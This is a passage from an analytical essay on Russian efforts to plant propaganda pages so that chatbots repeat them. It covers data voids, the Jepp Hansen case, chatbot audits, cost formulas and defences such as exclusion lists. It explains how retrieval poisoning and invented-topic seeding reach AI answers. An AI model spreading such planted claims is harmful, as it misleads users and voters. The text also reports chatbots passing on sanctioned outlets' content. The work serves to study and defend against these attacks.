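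Her main counterexample is Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish F-16 pilot. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media spread the story that Hansen had died there while training Ukrainian forces. Until then, searches for the name had turned up little more than an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. You.com's assistant and Meta's chatbot both repeated the story as fact. No newspaper could have covered Hansen beforehand, so the operation invented the pilot and supplied everything online about him.

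The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* describes the same tactic being used on search engines. It lists "strategic new terms" as one of five kinds of void. Manipulators coin a phrase, create pages about it, and only then push it into wider use. An invented pilot works the same way as an invented phrase.

Sadeghi argues that once dozens of sites have published a falsehood, chatbots will almost inevitably repeat it. The Hansen story doesn't show that dozens were necessary, since even a single page about him would have had no competition. She has more useful evidence from a later audit, which found that in May 2025 some chatbots no longer cited Pravda domains but still repeated the same Russian narratives, now with links to other propaganda sites. Extra copies can therefore keep a story within reach of a search after a developer has blocked the first site.

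Volume can also help by filling gaps in coverage. The Pravda network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, and although many are copies of the same stories, together they cover a huge range of subjects. Some of those subjects will have no other coverage, and the people running the network don't need to know which. Alyukov and colleagues take the lack of targeting as a sign that the network isn't trying to exploit these voids. They may be right about its intentions, but a network that republishes indiscriminately will fill some voids anyway. Both views can then be true, with voids explaining why a given page gets through and volume explaining why the network has pages on so many obscure claims.

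The network's translations also fill gaps in coverage in small languages. Sadeghi points to tests by *The Times* of London and a Nordic research group that found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

### What voids do to the price

If a handful of pages can fill a gap in coverage, the price of text hardly matters, since ten articles at 50 cents each cost $5. The entire Abu Dhabi experiment cost $1,080, or about $19 per invented topic, presumably excluding the researchers' salaries. An operator who works this way spends money mainly on a website that search engines already rank highly, someone to think up the story, and publicity, none of which is included in a price per article.

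The need for publicity is easy to overlook. A page about an invented pilot has no effect until somebody asks a chatbot about him, and nobody will ask without having heard his name. Guerra and colleagues assumed that the publicity had already happened and put the invented terms in their questions. Russian state media publicized the Hansen story, using a separate and much larger budget.

An operation can also publish on many subjects without planning, and then the cost per article does matter. If one article in 1,000 happens to cover an otherwise uncovered subject that somebody later asks about, each success costs $500 at 50 cents an article, or $50 at 5 cents. A worker paid $1,000 for a 20-day month also costs $50 a day, and could probably choose an uncovered subject and write a page about it in that time. On these assumptions, indiscriminate publishing is competitive with the worker at about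 5 cents an article, but costs ten times as much at the 50 cents in Delo's headline.

Voids also close, so an operator has to keep paying to exploit new ones. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages helps only briefly, because new ones can replace them, and that the lasting remedy is to publish something reliable on the subject. One good page from a fact-checker can be as effective as one planted page, but the propagandist chooses the subject and publishes first. For example, the Danish military could deny employing an F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen only after the story was circulating.

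## The view that chatbots reject most planted claims

A chatbot can retrieve a planted page and still tell the user that the page's claim is false. The argument that cheap publishing achieves little depends on how often this happens. Acceptance, the last of the four factors in the live-search formula, limits how often a chatbot repeats planted claims. If it accepts one planted claim in four, it will repeat such claims in at most a quarter of its answers, even when every search finds the planted page and every answer draws on it. Publishing fifty more copies can't raise the rate above that limit unless their apparent agreement makes the chatbot more likely to accept the claim.

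### Recent claims: the NPR and NewsGuard test

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested AI products with 30 questions based on false claims from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, the products rebutted about 75% of the claims. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than the chatbots. This may be because search companies have to summarise results for an enormous number of queries almost instantly, which favours using a small model and skimming a few pages.

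The claims, one of which concerned a fire at a monastery in Kyiv, were too recent for many of the models to have learned about them in training. The 75% figure is therefore mostly evidence about live search.

The remaining quarter probably includes answers that neither repeated nor rebutted the claim. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), 11 chatbots also debunked 75% of claims. They repeated 20% and gave no real answer to 5%, which NewsGuard combined into a "fail rate" of 25%. If the August 2026 answers split the same way, the products repeated about a fifth of the claims.

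Aud' results don't show a steady trend in how often chatbots reject planted claims. The 75% figure is well above the 48.2% that chatbots rebutted in NewsGuard's 2025 audit of Pravda stories. However, the fail rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, and such a large change in one month is probably due more to the choice of claims than to better models. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that by January 2026, the 11 leading chatbots were repeating more than 28% of a new set of ten claims.

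Thirty questions are also too few to rank products closely. For a product that rebuts a share p of n claims, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.75 and n at 30, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way, and two such products would have to differ by about 22 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The true margins are wider if several questions concern the same claim. In NewsGuard's *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* (2026), for example, Mistral's Le Chat repeated false claims about the war in Iran 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. With 30 prompts in each language, those rates represent 15 and 17 answers, a difference of only two.

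### Rebuttals depend on corrections

By August 2026, fact-checkers had had weeks or months to publish corrections of most of the claims in the NPR and NewsGuard test. Chatbots may answer quite differently on the day a story appears.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact saw this in a trial. Some chatbots gave a wrong answer about a false claim and corrected it days later, often citing Full Fact's article, while others kept giving the wrong answer. The charity recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked said an AI-generated picture of an airliner's cabin window was real. Full Fact's examples are mostly ordinary online falsehoods with no known link to Russia, but a planted story would benefit from the same delay.

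If chatbots take days to start rejecting a false claim, that can be long enough for an operation timed to an election. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. One case can't show how often this happens, but even if chatbots reject most planted claims, that does little to help a candidate targeted by one they repeat.

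The same dependence helps reconcile the 75% figure with the Global Disinformation Index's finding that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers on poorly covered subjects. NewsGuard tests claims it can show to be false, so someone has usually already published the evidence against them.

### Familiar narratives: the Estonian benchmark

In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language, a government-sponsored body, published a benchmark that excludes live search. The institute and Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks propaganda aimed at Estonia, identified 14 broad narratives in Russian influence operations, on subjects including the status of Crimea, the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states and the justification of the war in Ukraine. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the questions, like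 those of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, came in neutral, biased and malicious versions.

The researchers put 75 questions in Estonian, English and Russian to more than 50 models, a number that later grew to 60. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning it repeated Russian talking points. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Propastop's experts validated the grading.

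The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came first in early June, scoring 94.9 out of 100 and giving exemplary answers to 77% of the questions. Five other Claude models were in the top ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 88.9 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 82, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73, about the level of models from two years earlier. Claude Fable 5 later took first place with 95.2. Mistral's models, including its newest, Medium 3.5, were in the bottom third.

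Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 73 reflects its average grade, so it does not mean that the model repeated propaganda in 27% of its answers. If all ones would give 0 and all fives would give 100, a score of 73 corresponds to an average grade of about 3.9, and 94.9 to about 4.8. The lower average could come from many middling answers or from a few very bad ones among good ones. The scores are useful for comparing models with one another, but they can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 75%, which is on a different scale.

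A Claude model graded the answers and Claude models ranked highest, which warrants some suspicion because a model may give higher scores to answers written in the style of its own family. The experts' validation reduces this worry, as do the high rankings of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. People could also disagree about what the benchmark should reward. It measures whether a model avoids taking positions that Russia uses in its strategic narratives, but a position on the history of NATO, for instance, can serve Russia's purposes without being plainly false.

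With search off, the benchmark is the better test of whether propaganda has entered models through training. The leading models have evidently learned enough about these narratives to dispute them. The result is less informative about newly invented stories, which lack the huge amount of reliable material that exists on Crimea and the Baltic annexation.

24 Kanal reports that some of the models supported manipulative claims twice as often when a malicious question was in Russian as when it was in English or Estonian. It attributes the difference to training data, because state narratives saturate the Russian-language web. If that is right, the volume of text does influence what models learn, but this text comes from an entire state media system over many years, and the Pravda network's cheap articles can be only a small part of it.

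### Access to banned outlets

The strongest evidence against the view that chatbots reject most planted claims comes from the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF). In June and August 2026, it asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied. According to RSF, as quoted by The Insider, they summarised articles, retrieved headlines, and shared links and verbatim excerpts, without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe (formerly Le Chat) resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout.

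Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the three chatbots that complied sometimes produced full summaries even after opening web pages that explicitly said the outlets were under sanctions.

RSF argues that Meta AI's refusals prove compliance is technically possible. It has asked the European Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its duty to prevent systemic disinformation risks in ChatGPT, and wants the EU to start infringement proceedings over the other products. OpenAI said it took the findings seriously and would "look more closely" at them.

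These results do not contradict the 75%. NPR and NewsGuard measured whether AI products rebut false claims, while RSF measured whether chatbots supply material from banned publishers. A chatbot that accurately summarises an RT report and explains which parts are false has rebutted the claims but still got around the ban. Much of what RT publishes is true, or at least not plainly false, so a chatbot can pass on a page of its headlines without making a claim NewsGuard would count as false.

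Meta AI did best in RSF's test by declining to answer, but NewsGuard would count refusing to answer a question about a false claim as a failure. Lin and Blachez report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (2026) that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

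RSF's test also did not depend on planted articles. Its testers asked for outlets by name, and a user who does that already knows where the material comes from. The finding is serious for enforcing sanctions, but it is almost no evidence that publishing articles at 50 cents each changes what chatbots tell people who ask about something else.

### Why the same product ranks first and near last

The tests differ in what they asked for, whether the products could search the web, and what the researchers counted.

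| Test | What the researchers asked | Live search | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Questions built on recent false claims | Probably in use, given how recent the claims were | Rebuttals | About 75% on average |
| Estonian benchmark, June 2026 | Neutral, biased and malicious questions about 14 familiar narratives | Off | Grades from 1 to 5 | 94.9 for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 for Gemini 3.5 Flash |
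| Reporters Without Borders, June and August 2026 | Requests for news from sanctioned outlets | In use | Whether the chatbot supplied it | Five of six did, two of them only after repeated requests |
| NATO centre in Riga, autumn 2026 | Questions about Latvia's elections | In use | Links to hostile sources | 34.6% of answers in Russian, 4% in Latvian |

A model can be very good at recognising Russian talking points and still work with a search system that often returns Russian sources. Claude's models, for example, led the Estonian benchmark, but Claude also complied with RSF's requests. In the Riga study, 41.4% of Claude's Russian-language answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences. Only Gemini's figure was higher, at 57.5%. The figure was 20% for Google's AI summaries and 16.8% for OpenAI's search service.

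Google's AI summaries cited hostile sources about a third as often as Gemini did, although summaries of this kind were the weaker performers when NPR and NewsGuard counted rebuttals. A product's ranking in one citation test also doesn't reliably predict its ranking in another. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions containing Kremlin messages to the free versions of five chatbots, and Gemini did best and Grok did worst. Google may have changed how Gemini searches since then, but four questions are too few to tell.

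Developers' changes to these systems can have sudden effects. Shortly before Latvia's elections, Claude almost entirely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Propastop suggests that a change in search or filtering was the cause. Whatever the reason, an operator who had spent months getting pages into one product's results could suddenly lose that position.

The Riga researchers also found that when chatbots cited hostile sources on factual questions, the answers that could be checked were mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to describe how Latvian elections work, although Latvian official sites have the same information. However, only 5.4% of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. Questions without a simple factual answer were more exposed to hostile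 sources. Up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers cited them.

Most of those sources operated openly. The most cited was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives, and others included Russia's foreign ministry and Sputnik. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the references to hostile sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) also reports that exposure did not increase before the election, as it might have if a campaign of planted articles had been causing it. These findings are some of the best evidence that bulk publishing has achieved little, at least for questions about Latvian politics in the autumn of 2026.

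Language had a more consistent effect than the chatbot product. For 52 of the 54 questions, Russian answers cited hostile sources more often than Latvian answers did. A parallel study of Sweden's elections, with 13,476 answers in five languages, found such sources in 20.9% of Russian answers, 0.1% of Swedish answers, and less than 1% of answers in Arabic and in Somali. There is far less news in Somali than in Russian, so a shortage of material in a language does not by itself lead chatbots to Russian sources.

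How often chatbots repeat Chinese propaganda also depends on the language of the question. Another NewsGuard audit, Lin and Blachez's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), found that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the chatbots relying on different sources and systems in each language.

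A developer can influence a chatbot's answers more than anything on the web does. Euronews (2026) describes a study of six chatbots that included Alice, from the Russian company Yandex. Alice refused to answer questions in English and mostly gave Kremlin lines in Russian. When asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it began with a factually correct answer, then replaced it with a statement that it couldn't respond. The model had the right information, but something in the product suppressed it. Including Alice in an average would make chatbots look more vulnerable to planted articles, even though its answers didn't depend on any.

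### What an average of three-quarters hides

A simple average across products gives each one equal weight, but people use some more than others. If a chatbot fails on 15% of planted claims and a search summary fails on 45%, the simple average is 30%. But if nine out of ten people who ask about such claims see only the search summary and the rest use only the chatbot, the average weighted by use is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 45, or 42%. These figures are invented, but search summaries did worse in the NPR and NewsGuard test, so a simple average could well understate the failure rate people encounter.

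The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed among the claims. A failure rate of 25% could mean that each of eight stories gets through a quarter of the time, or that two get through every time and the other six never do. The second case is much better for a propagandist, who can test all eight on the chatbots and spend the publicity budget on the two that get through. Such an operator could do considerably better than NewsGuard's averages, which describe stories that its analysts selected.

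The number of failures depends far more on how often people ask about planted claims than on whether AI products rebut 70% or 80% of them. Suppose that users ask these products a billion questions a week and that one in 100,000 concerns a planted claim. If the products rebut 75% of the claims, 2,500 of the 10,000 answers fail each week, or 130,000 a year. If only one question in a million concerns a planted claim, the same rebuttal rate produces 13,000 failures a year.

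Web traffic gives a partial idea of the real scale. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) summarises research by Insight News Media, which found that AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites in the last three months of 2025, or about 3,300 a day. The number of answers containing such links must have been larger, since many users never open them. If users opened a link in one of every 50 such answers, there would have been 15 million of these answers. But the sites included RT and Sputnik, and some visitors had probably asked for them by name, as RSF's testers did.

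## The price of an article and the price of a changed answer

The three views of the evidence partly agree. NewsGuard accepts that chatbots handle well-documented events reliably, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that Pravda pages reach some answers on obscure claims. Both also found many rebuttals. The three views differ on whether extra copies of a story add anything after the first few, how often people ask the questions that chatbots get wrong, and whether the answers would have been right if nobody had planted anything.

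The volume view is right only if the thousandth copy of a story still raises the chance of a false answer. If the first few pages have nearly all the effect, as the data void view implies, an operator who publishes thousands is wasting money.

How often people ask such questions is harder to settle. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a false answer requires a very specific question, a poorly covered subject and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards, all at once, and that ordinary users are unlikely to run into this. Sadeghi points out that a false post on social media is public and shows its likes and shares, while a chatbot's false answer appears in a private conversation. People outside the AI companies therefore can't easily show that such answers are rare, though her point isn't evidence that they are common.

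A leading question or an RT article might have been enough to produce the same false answer even without the planting.

### Two campaigns at 50 cents an article

All of these disagreements affect the cost per changed answer, meaning total spending divided by the number of chatbot answers that would have been different without it:

cost per changed answer = n × c / (q × (p1 − p0))

Here n is the number of articles, c is the cost per article and q is the number of relevant questions users ask. The chance of a false answer is p1 with the planted articles and p0 without them. The table applies the formula to two invented campaigns, both paying 50 cents an article.

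| | Well-covered claim | Claim in a data void |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 10,000 | 20 |
| Total spending | $5,000 | $10 |
| Questions asked | 2,000 | 100 |
| Chance of a false answer without planting | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a false answer with planting | 10% | 55% |
| Changed answers | 100 | 50 |
| Cost per changed answer | $50 | $0.20 |

A changed answer costs 250 times as much in the first campaign as in the second, although an article costs the same in both. If the price of an article fell to 5 cents, a changed answer would cost $5 in the first campaign and 2 cents in the second, which is the same ratio.

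Extra copies can make even the second campaign expensive. Suppose its operator publishes 1,000 articles instead of 20 and the chance of a false answer stays at 55%. The average article still costs 50 cents, but the bill rises to $500 and each changed answer costs $10, because the extra 980 articles did not change any more answers.

Articles on a heavily covered subject can still be worth paying for. If users asked a million questions about it and 10,000 articles raised the chance of a false answer by only half a percentage point, the campaign would change 5,000 answers at $1 each. An audit of a few hundred answers could not detect such a small rise.

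The total should also include publicity. Adding $1,000 of publicity to the data void campaign raises the cost per changed answer from 20 cents to $20.20. Some publicity is cheap. Jon Roozenbeek, a psychologist at King's College London, told British MPs that verifying a fake social media account takes a SIM card, which costs pennies in the UK (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Disinformation diplomacy*, 2025).

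If the planting makes no difference, p1 equals p0 and no amount of spending will change an answer. The planting could also backfire, because 10,000 articles are more likely than a single page to attract fact-checkers, and their corrections could leave chatbots more accurate than before.

The Social Design Agency has also paid to reach people through Facebook advertisements, which gives a real price for comparison. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) draws on 480 leaked screenshots from Facebook's advertising software and the company's own earlier detection of more than 8,000 advertisements. It estimates that the agency's advertisements in the European Union earned Meta at least $338,000 and produced more than 123,000 clicks, or roughly $2.75 per click.

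At that rate, the $5,000 spent on the well-covered claim would have bought about 1,800 clicks, compared with 100 changed answers. The $10 spent on the data void would have bought three or four clicks, compared with 50 changed answers. Clicks and changed answers are not equivalent, because someone who clicks may distrust the page or close it at once, while someone who gets a false answer asked for the information and may be more willing to believe it. Neither figure measures whether anyone changed their mind.

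### What researchers have measured

Outsiders can estimate n fairly well and c roughly for the Pravda network. The audits give p1 only for questions that researchers chose. None of the audits and experiments described so far measured q (the number of times real users asked) or p0 for a real Kremlin claim.

Link counts can also be a misleading measure of a planted page's influence. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used.

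The Abu Dhabi experiment with invented topics comes close to measuring the difference between p1 and p0, since p0 was presumably near zero. About 22% of answers used the planted page without expressing doubt, and each topic cost about $19. Assuming 100 people asked about each topic, a changed answer would have cost about 90 cents. This figure does not apply to subjects with competing coverage.

For real claims, the closest thing to a comparison is the Index's test of an exclusion list, which named 191 sites that a chatbot's search must ignore. The researchers compared 34 answers Claude gave without the list with 34 matching answers it gave with the list. The excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one answer with it, so the list worked as a filter.

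It had no clear effect on how often Claude agreed with the claims (10 answers in one set and 13 in the other). Treating the two sets as independent samples gives a 95% margin of error of about ±22 percentage points on that difference, so the result is compatible with either a useful reduction in false answers or none. One plausible explanation is that unlisted sites carried the same claims. If so, the answers given with the list do not measure p0, because Claude could still reach some planted or republished text.

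AI companies could measure most of this without publishing anyone's conversations. They could get q from the aggregated usage data that Alyukov and colleagues want, by counting how often users ask about a set of known false claims. For live search, they could get the difference between p1 and p0 by running the same questions with and without the suspect sites in the search index. Measuring that difference for claims absorbed in training would be much more expensive, because a developer would have to train a second model without the planted text.

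### What operators report to their clients

A contractor can meet every target in its contract without changing any of a chatbot's answers. Martin Innes of Cardiff University told the same parliamentary committee that American court documents on the Social Design Agency list targets for the number of texts, images, memes and videos it produces. The agency also monitors more than 2,000 social media influencers, along with Western think tanks and news media, to see whether they repeat its narratives. This monitoring tries to measure results rather than output, but an influencer who repeats a narrative may have said the same thing without the agency's efforts.

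In 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to German and Estonian journalists. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, describes his study of the files in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video for Russia's presidential administration mentioned in its first sentence that Western researchers had exposed the campaign and named it Doppelgänger. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience is its client, the Kremlin. He also found its record-keeping so careless that he would not accept its claims of credit as evidence of any effect.

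Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a video from the leak that resembles a film trailer. The agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, appears in a hoodie labelled "Russian Ideological Troops" while on-screen text advertises "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". These figures measure output, as a price per article would.

Pamment and Tsurtsumia, in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, assessed the agency's capabilities from more than 3,000 leaked documents. They found that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the agency had used countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. Baker and Bengani report a similar example from the 2026 leak. Armenia's prime minister had to deny owning a French villa, and this was cited in one chat as a sign of the story's success. A contractor that counts denials as results can profit from a debunking as well as from a chatbot's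 false answer.

The people doing the work may have little interest in its effect. Vera Tolz, who studies Russian media at the University of Manchester, told MPs that the Russian state outsources such campaigns to paid workers. She cited research on troll factories in South Korea and near Saint Petersburg, where staff worked nine to five with a lunch break and put in as little effort as their quotas allowed. Many of their followers were relatives. A contractor with an article quota has the same incentive to put as little effort as possible into each article that counts towards it.

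Some spending may have a purpose other than persuasion. In *Kremlin Proxies and the Post-RT Western Media Landscape*, Hutchings, Voronovici and colleagues (2024) examined five Kremlin-backed operations, including the Pravda sites in English, French and German, around the 2024 European elections. They found that the operations' influence did not match the Russian state's considerable investment, and that Telegram posts often had almost no views. They suggest that the operations may exist partly to occupy Western researchers and fact-checkers, and that some launder payments to people friendly to the Kremlin. If so, a high price per article could be intentional, because the purpose would be to pay those people.

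### When alarmed reports do the advertising

Western coverage can make an operation look more successful than the evidence supports. One example is an automated summary in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes the Social Design Agency's "Project 2026" as thousands of fake websites "directly influencing AI outputs". Bloomberg's reporters had confirmed that 42 websites existed and described plans to influence chatbots, but had not shown that any chatbot's answer changed. The page is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a contractor could still paste it into a report to the Kremlin.

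A headline about a 50-cent price could serve the same purpose. A client could read it and conclude that influence over the world's leading AI models is cheap, without learning how many answers changed.

Rid thinks that too little exposure and too much both help the operators. He wants rigorous, sober reporting, preferably combined with action against the operation's websites and accounts. But he also says that press attention made the agency effective, which complicates his account. If alarm about Russian influence weakens trust in elections or the media, the campaign has had an effect even if nobody believed its stories. Similarly, Tolz regards the troll factory's work in the 2016 American election as an operational failure but a strategic success because of the publicity it received.

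Readers could also underestimate the threat. The University of Manchester's *Russia's covert propaganda network is largely ineffective, new study finds* describes research by Hutchings and colleagues, who measured visits, followers and views. Those numbers cover human audiences in 2024, not reach through chatbots. Tolz also limits her doubts to established Western democracies, and told MPs that Russian operations have had significant influence in Africa.

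### What defenders pay

Defenders can similarly divide their spending by the number of false answers they prevent. The result depends heavily on how many claims a measure covers. A developer who excludes a site protects the answers to all future questions that would have led a chatbot to it, while a fact-check usually protects answers about one story.

An exclusion list is easy to apply but hard to keep current. Sadeghi compares blocking the Pravda network to whack-a-mole, because its operators keep adding domains and other sites carry the same stories. Removing hostile sources can also make an answer less informative. Claude had to read Russian state media's reports of Volnoye's capture before it could warn that it had found no other source. If a list had hidden those reports, the user might not have learned where the claim came from.

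Wrongly excluded sites are a more serious problem when software compiles the list. Suppose a program checks 100,000 news sites, of which 1,000 belong to covert operations. If it catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, it excludes 950 covert sites and 990 legitimate ones. Human review would catch many mistakes, but it is slow, especially in small languages, where reviewers are scarce and losing one honest local outlet could create a data void.

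Human reviewers would also face hard cases. Excluding the Latvian outlet bb.lv, for example, would reduce the number of hostile sources in Russian-language answers, but it would also penalise a domestic outlet for its opinions. A rule against every site that links approvingly to the Pravda network would exclude The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Publishing the list and allowing appeals would help, but operators would also learn from the list which of their sites to replace.

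The choice of who compiles the list is also politically sensitive. The US government used an immigration policy to bar Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index, from travelling to the United States. In July 2026 the Index reported that a federal court had stayed the policy.

Source ratings let a developer rank a doubtful site lower or add a warning instead of removing it. NewsGuard's FAILSafe product supplements its ratings with a regularly updated set of debunked claims. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) promises guardrails that "completely" detoxify infected models. Because NewsGuard is describing its own product, this should be tested independently, ideally with claims that the company has not seen. A story cannot be added to the database until somebody has debunked it, so protection is weakest in the first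 hours. Developers who all buy ratings from one company would also all inherit its mistakes.

Defenders spend much more to take a site offline than operators spend to replace it. In September 2024 the US Justice Department moved to seize 32 domains used by the Social Design Agency and two other Russian organisations, according to Packet Storm's *Russian ‘Doppelganger’ influence campaign exposed through internal documents, seized accounts*. Rid guesses that the supporting affidavit took six to nine months to prepare. At the $100 per site assumed earlier, replacing all 32 would cost $3,200. Explainer's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”* reports that many of the campaign's sites went offline that September, but the campaign later returned, as the title indicates.

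Counting domains understates the value of the seizure, because the old sites' search ranking is lost and the affidavit published internal documents that researchers and AI companies can use to find other sites. Hosting companies can suspend sites much faster than a court case can, as with the three Armenian encyclopedia clones, but this depends on the host's cooperation. Western court orders also have little force in Russia, where the agency hosted nearly all of the 42 sites that Bloomberg confirmed.

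Sanctions can cut off payments and services if companies enforce them. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023, and the $338,000 in advertising estimated by CheckFirst all came later. Reporters Without Borders' chatbot tests exposed a similar gap in enforcement. Sanctions may raise an operator's unit cost by forcing it to use intermediaries and new companies, but they don't affect text already online under another name. Hutchings and colleagues add that Russian state actors exploit bans for propaganda, so a badly enforced ban can give them a grievance while they keep most of their audience.

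Reliable reporting is the only remedy that adds information. Suppose a newspaper spends $300 on an article about the claim in the data void example, and the chance of a false answer falls from 55% to 15%. The article prevents 40 false answers at $7.50 each if all 100 questions come after publication, or 20 at $15 each if only half do. Both figures are far above the operator's 20 cents, but below the $20.20 the operator pays once publicity is included. The newspaper also doesn't need to correct planted stories that nobody asks about.

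Sometimes a correction takes almost no effort to obtain. The Danish Defence Command rebutted the Jepp Hansen story in an email to NewsGuard, saying it had several employees by that name but none was an F-16 instructor. It is harder to disprove a claim that Russian troops hold a village. Checking it may require satellite images or a source nearby, and the operator can make up a claim about another village the next day.

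Tolz warned MPs that people who hear a false claim repeatedly may come to accept it, even when they hear it from fact-checkers. This risk is greater with broadcasting a correction than with publishing a page for chatbots to find, because people who ask a chatbot about a story have usually heard it already.

Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines display a warning when reliable results are scarce and pass it on to chatbots that use their results. Search engines already show such warnings, though inconsistently. A warning doesn't exclude any site and can appear before anyone has checked the story. It would also appear above accurate reports from the only newspaper in a small town, and users who see it too often may learn to ignore it.
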